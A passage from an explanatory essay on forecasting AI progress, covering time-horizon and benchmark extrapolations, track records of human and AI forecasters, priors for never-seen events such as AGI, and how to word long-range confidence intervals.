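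Kwa and colleagues' 80% interval for when AI will reach month-long tasks, mid-2028 to mid-2030, has not begun. If time horizons went back to doubling every 207 days after Opus 4.6, they would reach the month-long mark of 167 hours in April 2028, just before the interval begins. If they started from METR's noise-corrected figure of 7 hours 38 minutes, they would reach it in August 2028, just inside the interval.

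### Extrapolating benchmark scores

More models have benchmark scores than measured time horizons, so benchmark forecasts allow more backtests. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six forecasting methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. The simplest methods fit an S-curve that predicts a model's score directly from its release date or training compute. The others first use a straight line to predict the model's general ability, then an S-curve to turn ability into a score. The paper measures general ability either from performance across benchmarks or from users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers.

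Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earliest group and forecast the next, then added that group to the data and repeated the process. For the leading models, the typical error (root mean squared) was 8.2 percentage points for the best method, which used release date to predict a benchmark-based measure of ability, then used that measure to predict the score. Predicting the score from release date alone gave an error of 12.5 points, and the worst method gave 19.7. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, and the researchers say they have little evidence of how the methods would do over longer ones.

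They then forecast three other benchmarks for January 2026, using the method based on users' votes because votes were available for nearly all leading models. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people about the same benchmarks and two more.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Survey median for end of 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues, January 2026 | Result, end of 2025 |
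|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | – | 40.7% |

On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the human forecasters and the extrapolation made similar errors in the same direction. On RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches human experts, the extrapolation was much too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that it might be, because METR had made little effort to get the best performance out of the models used. Their forecasts of 87% and 66% in the table are for models with better tools and prompts, but they had no data on such models for RE-Bench.

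Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when a model would reach a score of 1 on RE-Bench, giving a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The best score had reached 1.13 by the end of 2025, a year before their central date, though it covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. This probably counts as a correct forecast, but the interval was nearly eight years wide.

### What people forecast

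In a forecasting contest that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt began in 2021, forecasters underestimated progress on MATH, a set of competition math problems. Their median forecast for the best score by June 2022 was about 13%, but the actual score was about 50%, far into the upper tail of their distribution. In 2022, Steinhardt and colleagues made new forecasts for MATH and for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. According to Pimpale and colleagues, these forecasts drew on factors such as the supply of training data and algorithmic progress.

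Respondents to the 2025 survey did much better on benchmarks, but they weren't typical forecasters. AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, recruited them mostly through its newsletter and social media. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). During that time OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so some respondents had much better information than others.

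Their forecasts of the wider effects of AI were less accurate. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI calculates that even from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, the threefold growth that the more optimistic respondents expected would have produced only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8 times. Respondents overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, with a median forecast of 2% and a result of about 0.6%.

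The survey also asked respondents how likely OpenAI was to raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average squared error of these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would get by answering 50% every time. Three outcomes are too few to show that the respondents had no skill, but they provide no evidence that the respondents had any.

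The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP. On LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, the panel's median forecast was 14%, but AI systems reached 33%. FRI also asked respondents what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios as the best match for reality, and at first reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. It corrected the wording after a reader of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out in a comment that someone who expects 55% of a panel to choose a scenario may be almost certain that it will be the most popular choice.

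### A scenario that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027* is easier to check than most scenarios because it included numerical predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the actual pace of progress on each measure with the predicted pace and found that progress overall was about 65% as fast as predicted. The group later put the figure at about 75%.

The biggest benchmark shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027* predicted that the score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. The estimated boost that AI gives to AI research was behind the forecast, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how large it already was at the start of 2025.

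The overall grade depends on how the group averages the results. Counting each of the 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. But seven of them concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so the group averages within each category first. It considers measures of capability more informative, because it is most uncertain about how much capability a given amount of computing power will produce. This argument is reasonable, but the forecasters were grading themselves and made it after seeing the results.

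The group's grade for time horizons depends on which version of its *AI 2027* forecast it uses. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve it originally published, which contained an error. The same growth was surprisingly fast compared with METR's long-run trend.

The end of 2026 will be a harder test. In the same central run, the 80% time horizon reaches about three working weeks (120 hours) by then. Claude Opus 4.6's was about 70 minutes in February. Reaching 120 hours by the end of December would take 6.7 doublings, or one every seven weeks.

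The group estimates that, at 65% of the predicted pace, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Because it expects computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly, it shifts that period to mid-2028 to mid-2030. The group's timelines lengthened during 2025, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes them as slightly shorter again. Medians on the forecasting platform Metaculus have also moved later, after a long period of moving earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on Metaculus's criteria for general AI went from about 50 years away to about five.

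A later median date does not show that the earlier forecast was wrong, because medians tend to move later while the event has not happened. Suppose the chance of arrival is the same every year and the median is five years away. If a year passes without the event, the median is still five years away, so the date is now a year later without any other news. A long run of revisions towards earlier dates is more suspicious. Forecasters who expect to raise a probability later should raise it now, so repeated increases suggest that they were reacting too slowly.

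### How much a few related outcomes can show

Suppose someone suspects that a forecaster's 80% intervals contain only 50% of outcomes. A miss is 2.5 times as likely if the suspicion is right (50% instead of 20%), and a hit is 1.6 times as likely if the intervals do contain 80% (80% instead of 50%). Starting from even odds, three independent misses would raise the odds in favour of the suspicion to about 16 to 1.

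But AI outcomes are often related. Claude Opus 4.5 was already 1.1 doublings above the 207-day trend in November 2025, ten weeks before Opus 4.6, and that was more than half of Opus 4.6's excess. The two results therefore largely measure the same departure from the trend. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks are correlated too. If each pair of forecast errors has a correlation of 0.5 (an illustrative figure), the five results provide about as much information about the average error as 1.7 independent ones.

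The survey's published medians can't show whether people's intervals were too narrow, but if the medians were calibrated, about half of the outcomes should be above them. Five of the seven numerical results were above the median. Even if the outcomes were independent, five or more would be above it 23% of the time, so this is very weak evidence that the respondents were too cautious. Steinhardt's result is much stronger evidence, because the forecasters had considered that value very unlikely. It counts heavily against their distribution for that benchmark, though not against every forecast they made.

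A hit rate is even harder to interpret when the predictions have no stated probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own predictions. Its *Predictions* (2026) counts 31 hits (53%), 8 partial hits and 20 misses among 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024, and 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses among the ten from 2025. A 53% hit rate would be excellent if each event had a 20% chance of happening and poor if each had a 90% chance.

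Forecasts that come partly true are also hard to score, because someone has to decide afterwards what the prediction meant. *Hurtling through 2026* reviews a prediction about how well AI would play the computer game Slay the Spire 2 without special preparation. One project's AI agents won 6 of 10 games at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one, but they used software designed for the game. The review concludes that the prediction has not clearly failed yet.

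A few independent outcomes can show that a forecast distribution was badly wrong, but it would take dozens to confirm that intervals labeled 80% or 90% contain the outcome that often. The outcomes so far also come from forecasts made about a year ahead, so even a perfect score would be weak support for an interval that reaches ten years ahead.

### Should accurate forecasters get more weight?

A better record of forecasting AI is a reason to trust someone's long-range forecasts more only if the record reflects skill and that skill carries over to questions about the distant future.

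Luck can produce large differences in scores when many people answer a few questions. If 421 equally skilled forecasters had scores that varied only by chance, the best score would typically be about three standard deviations above average. In the 2025 survey, the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra came third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly places highly in forecasting competitions, came 14th. Their earlier records make skill a more plausible explanation for their results than for an unknown winner's.

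Accuracy over one year may not show which long-range view is right. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group made bolder benchmark forecasts, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The second group did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

FRI examined the same question using its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records on short-range questions, and 80 experts estimated the risk of human extinction. A 2025 follow-up compared their near-term forecasts with what had happened and found no clear relation between the accuracy of those forecasts and estimates of long-run risk. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The Vox article *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast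 AI progress* (2025) sums up the result by saying that everyone was wrong.

Two people can agree about next year's benchmarks and still disagree about the next 20 years. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who argues that general AI is decades away. They disagree about how much benchmark scores indicate about progress towards AI that can replace human workers. A correct benchmark forecast can't settle that disagreement, so it shouldn't make either person's date for such AI much more credible.

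Track records are more useful when the new questions resemble the old ones. If one forecaster gave a surprising result a 10% chance and another gave it 2%, the result favours the first by five to one on similar questions. Applying that ratio to their estimates for 2040 assumes that both kinds of forecast depend on the same skill, which neither the survey nor the tournament supports.

### AI systems as forecasters

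AI systems can answer thousands of forecasting questions, so their calibration is much easier to test. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 AI models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The models could search news articles up to August 2025, and the answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with intervals that contained the correct answer 79.1% of the time. Grok 4 reached 76.4%, GPT-5.4 75.3% and the weakest model 61.5%. With 1,000 independent questions, chance would typically move a rate of 79% by only about 1.3 points, so it can't explain the shortfall from 90%.

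Coverage alone would reward a model for giving absurdly wide intervals. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore also used a score that adds the interval's width to a penalty for missing. On a logarithmic scale, for a 90% interval from *l* to *u* and an outcome *y* above it, the score is

$$(\log u-\log l)+20\,(\log y-\log u).$$

Lower scores are better, and a miss below the interval carries the same penalty as a miss above it. GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 but a better score, because it placed its intervals more precisely.

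Most models' forecast intervals contained over 80% of outcomes between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000. This gap may exaggerate the models' difficulty with large numbers. Sorting questions by their answers selects cases in which the outcome was higher than expected, so even a well-calibrated forecaster will look overconfident on the largest outcomes.

Models also have trouble forecasting scientific progress. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions about 4,760 scientific advances. None scored above 53% on whether a described advance would happen, while always answering no would have scored 57%. Every model also dated the advances too late, by an average of 5 to 36 months depending on the model. But the sample contains only advances published by March 2026, so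 it excludes, for example, an advance that a model expected in 2025 but that arrives in 2030. Because of this exclusion, even an unbiased forecaster would have dated the sampled advances too late on average.

The most relevant test for long-range AI forecasts is one in which fast growth may stop. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) compared models' general capability with the quality of their forecasts at different numbers of weeks ahead. One dataset contained 1,339 measles seasons in US states from 1928 to 1962. The models received 12 weeks of rising case numbers and forecast the following weeks. More capable models did better at two weeks ahead (rank correlation between capability and forecast quality of 0.64) but worse at 20 weeks (−0.41, 95% interval −0.69 to −0.03).

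Merrill and colleagues traced the problem to the upper part of the forecasts. More capable models detected the growth and raised their 90% quantiles to follow it, but hardly changed their 10% quantiles, so the high quantiles were far above the outcome when growth stopped. The correlation was −0.62 in simulated epidemics that grew exponentially before declining, but +0.61 in series that grew linearly before a similar fall. The problem was therefore the combination of accelerating growth and a break in the trend.

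When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 1980s Brazilian prices, it mentioned that a currency reform might stop the hyperinflation but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. Telling models that a series showed COVID-19 cases in a particular country reversed the effect, but telling them that a series showed hyperinflation made no difference.

The result depends partly on how Merrill and colleagues scored the forecasts. They used the continuous ranked probability score, where *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most *z*:

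$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[z\ge y]\bigr)^2\,dz$$

The term in bold is 1 for values of *z* at or above the outcome *y* and 0 below it. On a linear scale, the score penalizes a forecast ten times too high far more than one ten times too low, which especially disadvantages models that extrapolate growth. A logarithmic scale, which forecasters usually use for time horizons, would reduce that difference. If growth continues, the higher quantiles may turn out to be right.

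Yes-or-no questions hide these errors because the penalty for each answer has a limit. A model that forecasts a million cases and one that forecasts ten million can get the same score on whether there will be more than a thousand. In a simulated strategy game, Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the distant future but worse at forecasting the actual values. Anyone who weights AI forecasters by their record on yes-or-no questions could therefore give the most weight to those with the worst long-range intervals.

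## Can a quantile be given for something that has never happened?

Some of the highest-stakes AI forecasts concern events that have never happened, such as the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) or a catastrophe caused by AI. The only direct data are the years without the event. A forecaster can calculate quantiles from these data, but the results depend mostly on assumptions that the data can't test.

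### Counting the quiet years

Suppose that an event has the same unknown chance *p* of happening every year, and that *n* years have passed without it. The exact 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which *n* quiet years in a row would have had only a 5% probability:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05,\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

After seven years, the interval runs from zero to an upper bound of about 35%. Because it includes zero, it is consistent with the event never happening and puts no upper limit on when the event could happen.

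Laplace's rule of succession, from the 18th century, gives a single estimate instead. It treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. After *n* quiet years, the estimated chance for the next year is 1/(*n* + 2), and the chance of another *k* quiet years is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1). Setting that chance equal to 1 − *q* gives the *q* quantile of the remaining wait:

$$k_q = (n+1)\,\frac{q}{1-q}$$

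| Quiet years so far | 95% upper bound on yearly chance | Laplace's estimate for next year | Median wait (Laplace) | 90% quantile of wait (Laplace) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35% | 11% | 8 years | 72 years |
| 70 | 4.2% | 1.4% | 71 years | 639 years |

Laplace's rule therefore does give quantiles, but each one is a fixed multiple of *n* + 1, so the forecast contains no information about the event except how long ago someone started counting.

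Both rows could describe AGI in 2026. METR's record of time horizons goes back about seven years, to 2019, and AI research goes back about 70, to 1956. Starting the count in 2019 makes the estimated probability of AGI next year eight times as high as starting it in 1956. The count from 1956 includes decades when computers were far too weak, while the count from 2019 leaves out most of the failed attempts.

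The assumption of a constant chance matters even more. Suppose instead that the event's rate λ doubles every year, where the chance of a quiet year is e^(−λ). Seven quiet years then limit the sum of the seven past rates to about 3, again at the 95% level. But the doubling makes next year's rate slightly higher than all the past rates combined, so the upper bound on the chance of the event next year is about 95%, whether there have been 7 quiet years or 70.

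### Semi-informative priors for AGI

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made these choices explicit for AGI. It defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 when counting started in 1956, 7% when it started in 1800, and 43% when it started in 2000. Davidson objected that the rule also implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Counting each month as a separate trial would raise the ten-year figure to 99%, even though the research itself would be the same.

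Davidson's framework replaces Laplace's fixed assumptions with four inputs:

- The date from which failures count.
- The definition of a trial, such as a calendar year or a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system.
- The first-trial probability, or the chance of success on the first attempt.
- The number of "virtual successes", which sets how quickly failures lower the estimate.

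If the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and there are *v* virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after *n* failures is

$$\frac{1}{N+n/v}.$$

Laplace's rule is the case with *N* = 2 and *v* = 1. Its estimate falls from 1/2 to 1/66 after 64 failures. With Davidson's central first-trial probability of 1/300, the estimate falls only to 1/364 after the same failures. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from 64 years without it, so the forecast depends mainly on the first-trial probability.

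Davidson set this input by comparing AGI with other ambitious projects, including 11 scientific and technological advances with a median completion time of 75 years. A list of completed projects can't show how often such projects fail. Davidson calls all the arguments for this input fairly weak. Davidson's preferred range, 1/1000 to 1/100, gave the following chances of AGI by 2036.

| Definition of a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
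|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last two definitions give higher results because Davidson expected research effort and computing power to grow quickly, so more trials fall in the years before 2036.

Davidson then averaged over several versions and reweighted them by the failures so far, much as Bayesian model averaging reweights growth curves by their fit. For example, suppose first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 start with equal weight. After 64 failures, their weights are about 7%, 36% and 56%, because the first version gave AGI a high probability of arriving by then. The reweighting lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%.

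Davidson's final estimates in 2021 for the probability of AGI were 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. They included a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible. If AGI did not arrive by 2025, the estimate for 2036 fell to 4.6%, partly because fewer years remained. The range comes from different choices of inputs, so it has no stated coverage. Davidson suggested testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but left this to future work.

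A reader's comment on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objects that AGI research has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson acknowledges that real research isn't a series of independent trials with a constant chance of success, but argues that the inputs matter more than this assumption. In a version where several steps had to succeed in sequence, the yearly chances were much lower at first but came within a factor of two of the simpler model's after about 50 years. This agreement depends on not knowing how many steps remain.

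The framework deliberately excludes evidence about what AI systems can do, so it provides a starting point for 2021. A forecaster in late 2026 has five more years of the evidence it excludes.

### Extending a tail past the largest observation

Some unprecedented events are extreme versions of common ones. A town that has never had an eight-metre flood may have measured hundreds of smaller ones. Extreme value theory uses the largest of these to estimate how often larger ones will occur. In its basic form, it assumes the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Under fairly general conditions, the far tail of that distribution approaches one of three forms.

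Suppose a river exceeds five metres once in ten years and six metres once in 100 years. All three forms in the table match those two levels.

| Form of the tail | Level exceeded once in 1,000 years | Once in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each tenfold increase in rarity adds one metre (Gumbel) | 7.0 m | 8.0 m |
| Each tenfold increase multiplies the level by 1.2 (heavy tail) | 7.2 m | 8.6 m |
| Each increase is half the previous one (upper limit at 7 m) | 6.5 m | 6.75 m |

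The form makes little difference at first, but it determines whether an eight-metre flood is rare or impossible. A century of data would contain only about one flood above six metres, so even the second starting level would be uncertain.

A change in the river can cause a larger error than choosing the wrong type of curve. If new buildings upstream raise every flood by a metre, each high level becomes ten times as frequent under the Gumbel tail. The old record contains no sign of this change, however well the curve fits it.

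Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied extreme value theory to AI. A developer may test a model on a thousand queries before releasing it to users who send billions. The model may behave well in every test response and still have a small chance of producing an unwanted one, such as dangerous chemical information. Jones and colleagues estimated this chance, *p*, for each test query and converted it to a score:

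$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

They assumed a Gumbel tail, in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to estimate the score of the riskiest query in a much larger set.

The tests used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among as many as 90,000, extrapolating by up to almost three orders of magnitude. Misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across its tests of this kind, the paper also gives a figure of 72%, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, those outside a factor of ten missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

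A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

These forecasts are single numbers without intervals, so they have no stated coverage to test. The line is fitted to ten scores, so a different sample of test queries can change it considerably. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but a billion is about 10,000 times their largest test. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution, whereas real users may change how they use a model once they learn what it can do.

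The formula in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shows how much this matters. If *F*(τ) is the share of queries whose risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds τ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

If one query in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, the chance that at least one of 1,000 queries will exceed it is about 10%. If users' behaviour changes and the rate rises to one in 1,000, the chance is about 63%.

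The first AGI is hard to treat as a tail event, because there is no series of smaller AGIs to measure. An AI catastrophe might be an extreme version of more common incidents, but new models, uses and safeguards keep changing the process that produces those incidents.

### When the argument itself may be unsound

A model can also give a tiny probability for an event without any past cases, by reasoning from theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a result holds only if the reasoning is right. Let *X* be the event and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. The full probability is

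$$P(X)=P(A)\,P(X\mid A)+P(\neg A)\,P(X\mid \neg A).$$

Suppose a safety analysis puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is unsound, in which case the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The case where the analysis is sound contributes 0.99 in a million to the overall chance, and the case where it is unsound contributes 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million. Making the analysis more precise would hardly change that total, because about 90% of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

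Ord and colleagues give several reasons to think that unsound arguments are common. One study estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. A sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11% of their statistical results. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15 because they had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7.

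Models that forecast AI progress have a worse record. METR corrected a mistake in its fitting code in March 2026, and corrections to the AI Futures Project's model moved a median date by more than two years. Giving such a model only a 1% chance of a serious flaw would therefore be optimistic.

Doubt about the argument behind a forecast raises very low probabilities and lowers very high ones, so it affects the outer quantiles most. Suppose a trend model gives a 99% chance of some AI milestone by 2035, but there is a 20% chance that the model is unsound, in which case the milestone's chance is 40%. The overall chance is then 87%, so the 90% quantile falls after 2035 instead of before it. With the same doubts, a 50% estimate would fall only to 48%.

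### Where the missing probability could come from

Ord and colleagues consider *P*(*X* | ¬*A*) the hardest term to estimate. Without an estimate of it, the safety analysis in the example shows only that the total probability is between about one in a million and just over 1%.

A forecaster could use the estimate they would have made without the argument, which for AGI could be a prior like Davidson's. But discovering a flaw can be evidence too. Someone who learns that a safety calculation omitted a dangerous reaction should be more worried than someone who never saw the calculation.

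A second, independent argument can also limit the term. Physicists assessing whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole argued that any black hole would quickly decay. If that were wrong, they expected it to lose its electric charge only under physics that also made it decay. If both arguments failed, the survival of dense stars under natural bombardment by high-energy particles suggested that such black holes were harmless. Each argument reduces the risk left by the previous one, but by much less if they share a mistaken assumption.

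*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of these physicists spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. A number that small adds practically nothing to the total probability, so any credible chance of a flaw in the reasoning matters more.

Smaller events provide a better check where they exist. If a model also predicts minor accidents, their observed frequency can show whether those predictions are roughly right. A model that predicts too few minor accidents deserves less trust about major ones, though accurate predictions of minor accidents don't prove that the model is right about the extremes.

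The remaining source is expert judgement, which can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey of AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction ranged from 38% to 51% across wordings. Such answers vary too much to determine the second term precisely, but they don't support setting it near zero.

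Ord and colleagues answer the objection that this reasoning could prohibit everything. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. They also apply the argument to their own paper. In their main example, allowing for a flaw raises a risk from one in a billion to one in a million. Even if their method had a 90% chance of being wrong, the combined estimate would be about one in ten million, still 100 times the original.

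### Dates that may never arrive

A date forecast has to allow for the possibility that the event never happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) handles this by asking separately how likely AGI is before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, when. The median answers from its panel of AI experts were 80% and 2050, and those from superforecasters were 80% and 2047.

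The experts' 2050 is easy to mistake for an even chance of AGI by 2050. If *G*(*t*) is the probability of arrival by year *t*, given arrival before 2100, the overall probability is

$$F(t)=0.8\,G(t).$$

| Year | Probability if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

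The overall median is the 62.5% quantile of the conditional distribution, because 0.5/0.8 is 0.625. Linear interpolation between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065 gives a date of about 2057. The range from 2039 to 2065 contains half of the conditional probability but only 40% of the total. The overall 90% quantile does not fall before 2100, and the survey gives no information about whether it falls later.

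This calculation treats the panel as one person with one distribution, but each published figure is a median across many people. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 30%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 90%, 20% and 50% respectively. Multiplying the medians, 80% and 50%, gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. But multiplying each panelist's own two figures gives about 86%, 16% and 15%, with a median of 16%.

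Multiplying the medians would work if panelists who gave AGI a higher chance always expected it sooner, because the same person would then be in the middle on both questions. That pattern is plausible but unlikely to hold perfectly. An exact answer requires multiplying each panelist's two answers and then taking the median.

The event is also unusual in that it happens when more than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts could take years to agree that a system meets this standard.

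### Probabilities without repeated cases

A Bayesian forecaster can reply that none of this requires past cases, because a probability expresses a degree of belief. It must be coherent, meaning consistent with the forecaster's other probabilities. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and thinks that, if it does, there is a 50% chance it will come by 2050 must give it a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. If they say 25% instead, another person can combine bets at their stated odds to make a guaranteed profit.

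*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives a practical version of this reply. Engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large set of trials either. People managing risks often have to use rough expert probabilities, because doing nothing also has risks.

The reply justifies giving a number, but coherence is a weak test of whether the number is any good. One person can coherently give AGI by 2050 a 1% chance and another a 90% chance. Evidence can favour one over the other, but it may do so slowly. If one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance each year and another gives it 1%, ten years without the event favour the 1% forecast by only 2.6 to 1. An occurrence in the first year would favour the 10% forecast by 10 to 1.

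Near-term questions give faster feedback. In the same Forecasting Research Institute survey, the experts' median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' median year for reaching eight hours was 2030, but if the time horizon doubled every 131 days, it would grow from METR's figure to eight hours in about six months. Reaching eight hours that soon would be evidence that the experts underestimate progress on software tasks. It would be weaker evidence about the AGI date, which also depends on how well those tasks represent other work.

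Revisions to a forecast are another partial check on it. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, found that all five types of expert it examined had shortened their AGI estimates in recent years, and judged none of the forecasts especially reliable. Agreement among these groups is only weak evidence of reliability, because they read the same news.

Conditional forecasts are harder to check because their condition may never occur. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked many of its risk questions under stated scenarios for AI progress. If progress follows a different path, nobody can score those answers directly.

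Very small probabilities are the hardest to check by waiting. Ruling out a constant yearly risk of 11 in a million at the 95% level would take about 270,000 years without the event. Until then, we can test such a number only by examining the argument behind it and checking whether the smaller events it predicts occur.

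## How should a long-range forecast state its confidence?

Forecasters can word the same calculation in several ways, and the wording affects what a reader can safely do with it. As an example, take a forecast of when an AI system will reach a 50% time horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. From Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, that is *d* = 7.4 doublings away. In Farmer and Lafond's random walk, the chance that the time horizon is above the target *h* years later is

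$$P(h)=F_{m-1}\!\left(\frac{\mu h-d}{K\sqrt{h+h^2/m}}\right).$$

As before, μ is the yearly growth in doublings, *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate it, and *K* is the size of the yearly shocks. *F* is the cumulative probability of the *t* distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom.

With *K* set at one doubling a year, METR's trend since 2019 (μ = 1.86, *m* = 7) gives an 80% interval of August 2028 to November 2032. The faster trend since 2023 (μ = 2.79, *m* = 3) gives September 2027 to April 2031. Growth could also level off below 2,000 hours, in which case no system would ever reach the target. The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes the 12-hour starting value is exact.

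### Six ways to word one forecast

| Form | How the forecast reads |
|---|---|
| Conditional on a named model | If the trend since 2019 continues with shocks of one doubling a year, there is an 80% chance of arrival between August 2028 and November 2032. |
| Separate interval for each model | Trend since 2019: August 2028 to November 2032. Trend since 2023: September 2027 to April 2031. Levelling off: never. |
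| Lowered level | August 2028 to November 2032, with a 50% chance instead of 80%, because the model may be wrong. |
| Range of probabilities | The chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is between 53% and 77%. |
| Scenarios without probabilities | The recent pace lasts and AI gets there in autumn 2028; the older pace returns and it takes until early 2030; or growth levels off and it never does. |
| Limit on forecast distance | In February 2028, the time horizon will be between 32 and 780 hours (80% interval, trend since 2019). We give no percentages for later dates. |

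A conditional interval is the easiest to check, because a reader who doubts the growth rate can substitute another. But people often drop the "if" when they repeat the forecast, and the 80% can then seem like the chance of the event itself.

Giving a separate interval for each model shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of model, but readers may mistake the dates the intervals share for a cautious consensus. Both trends' intervals include August 2028 to April 2031, yet the chance that the date falls in that period is only 37% when the two trends and the plateau are weighted equally.

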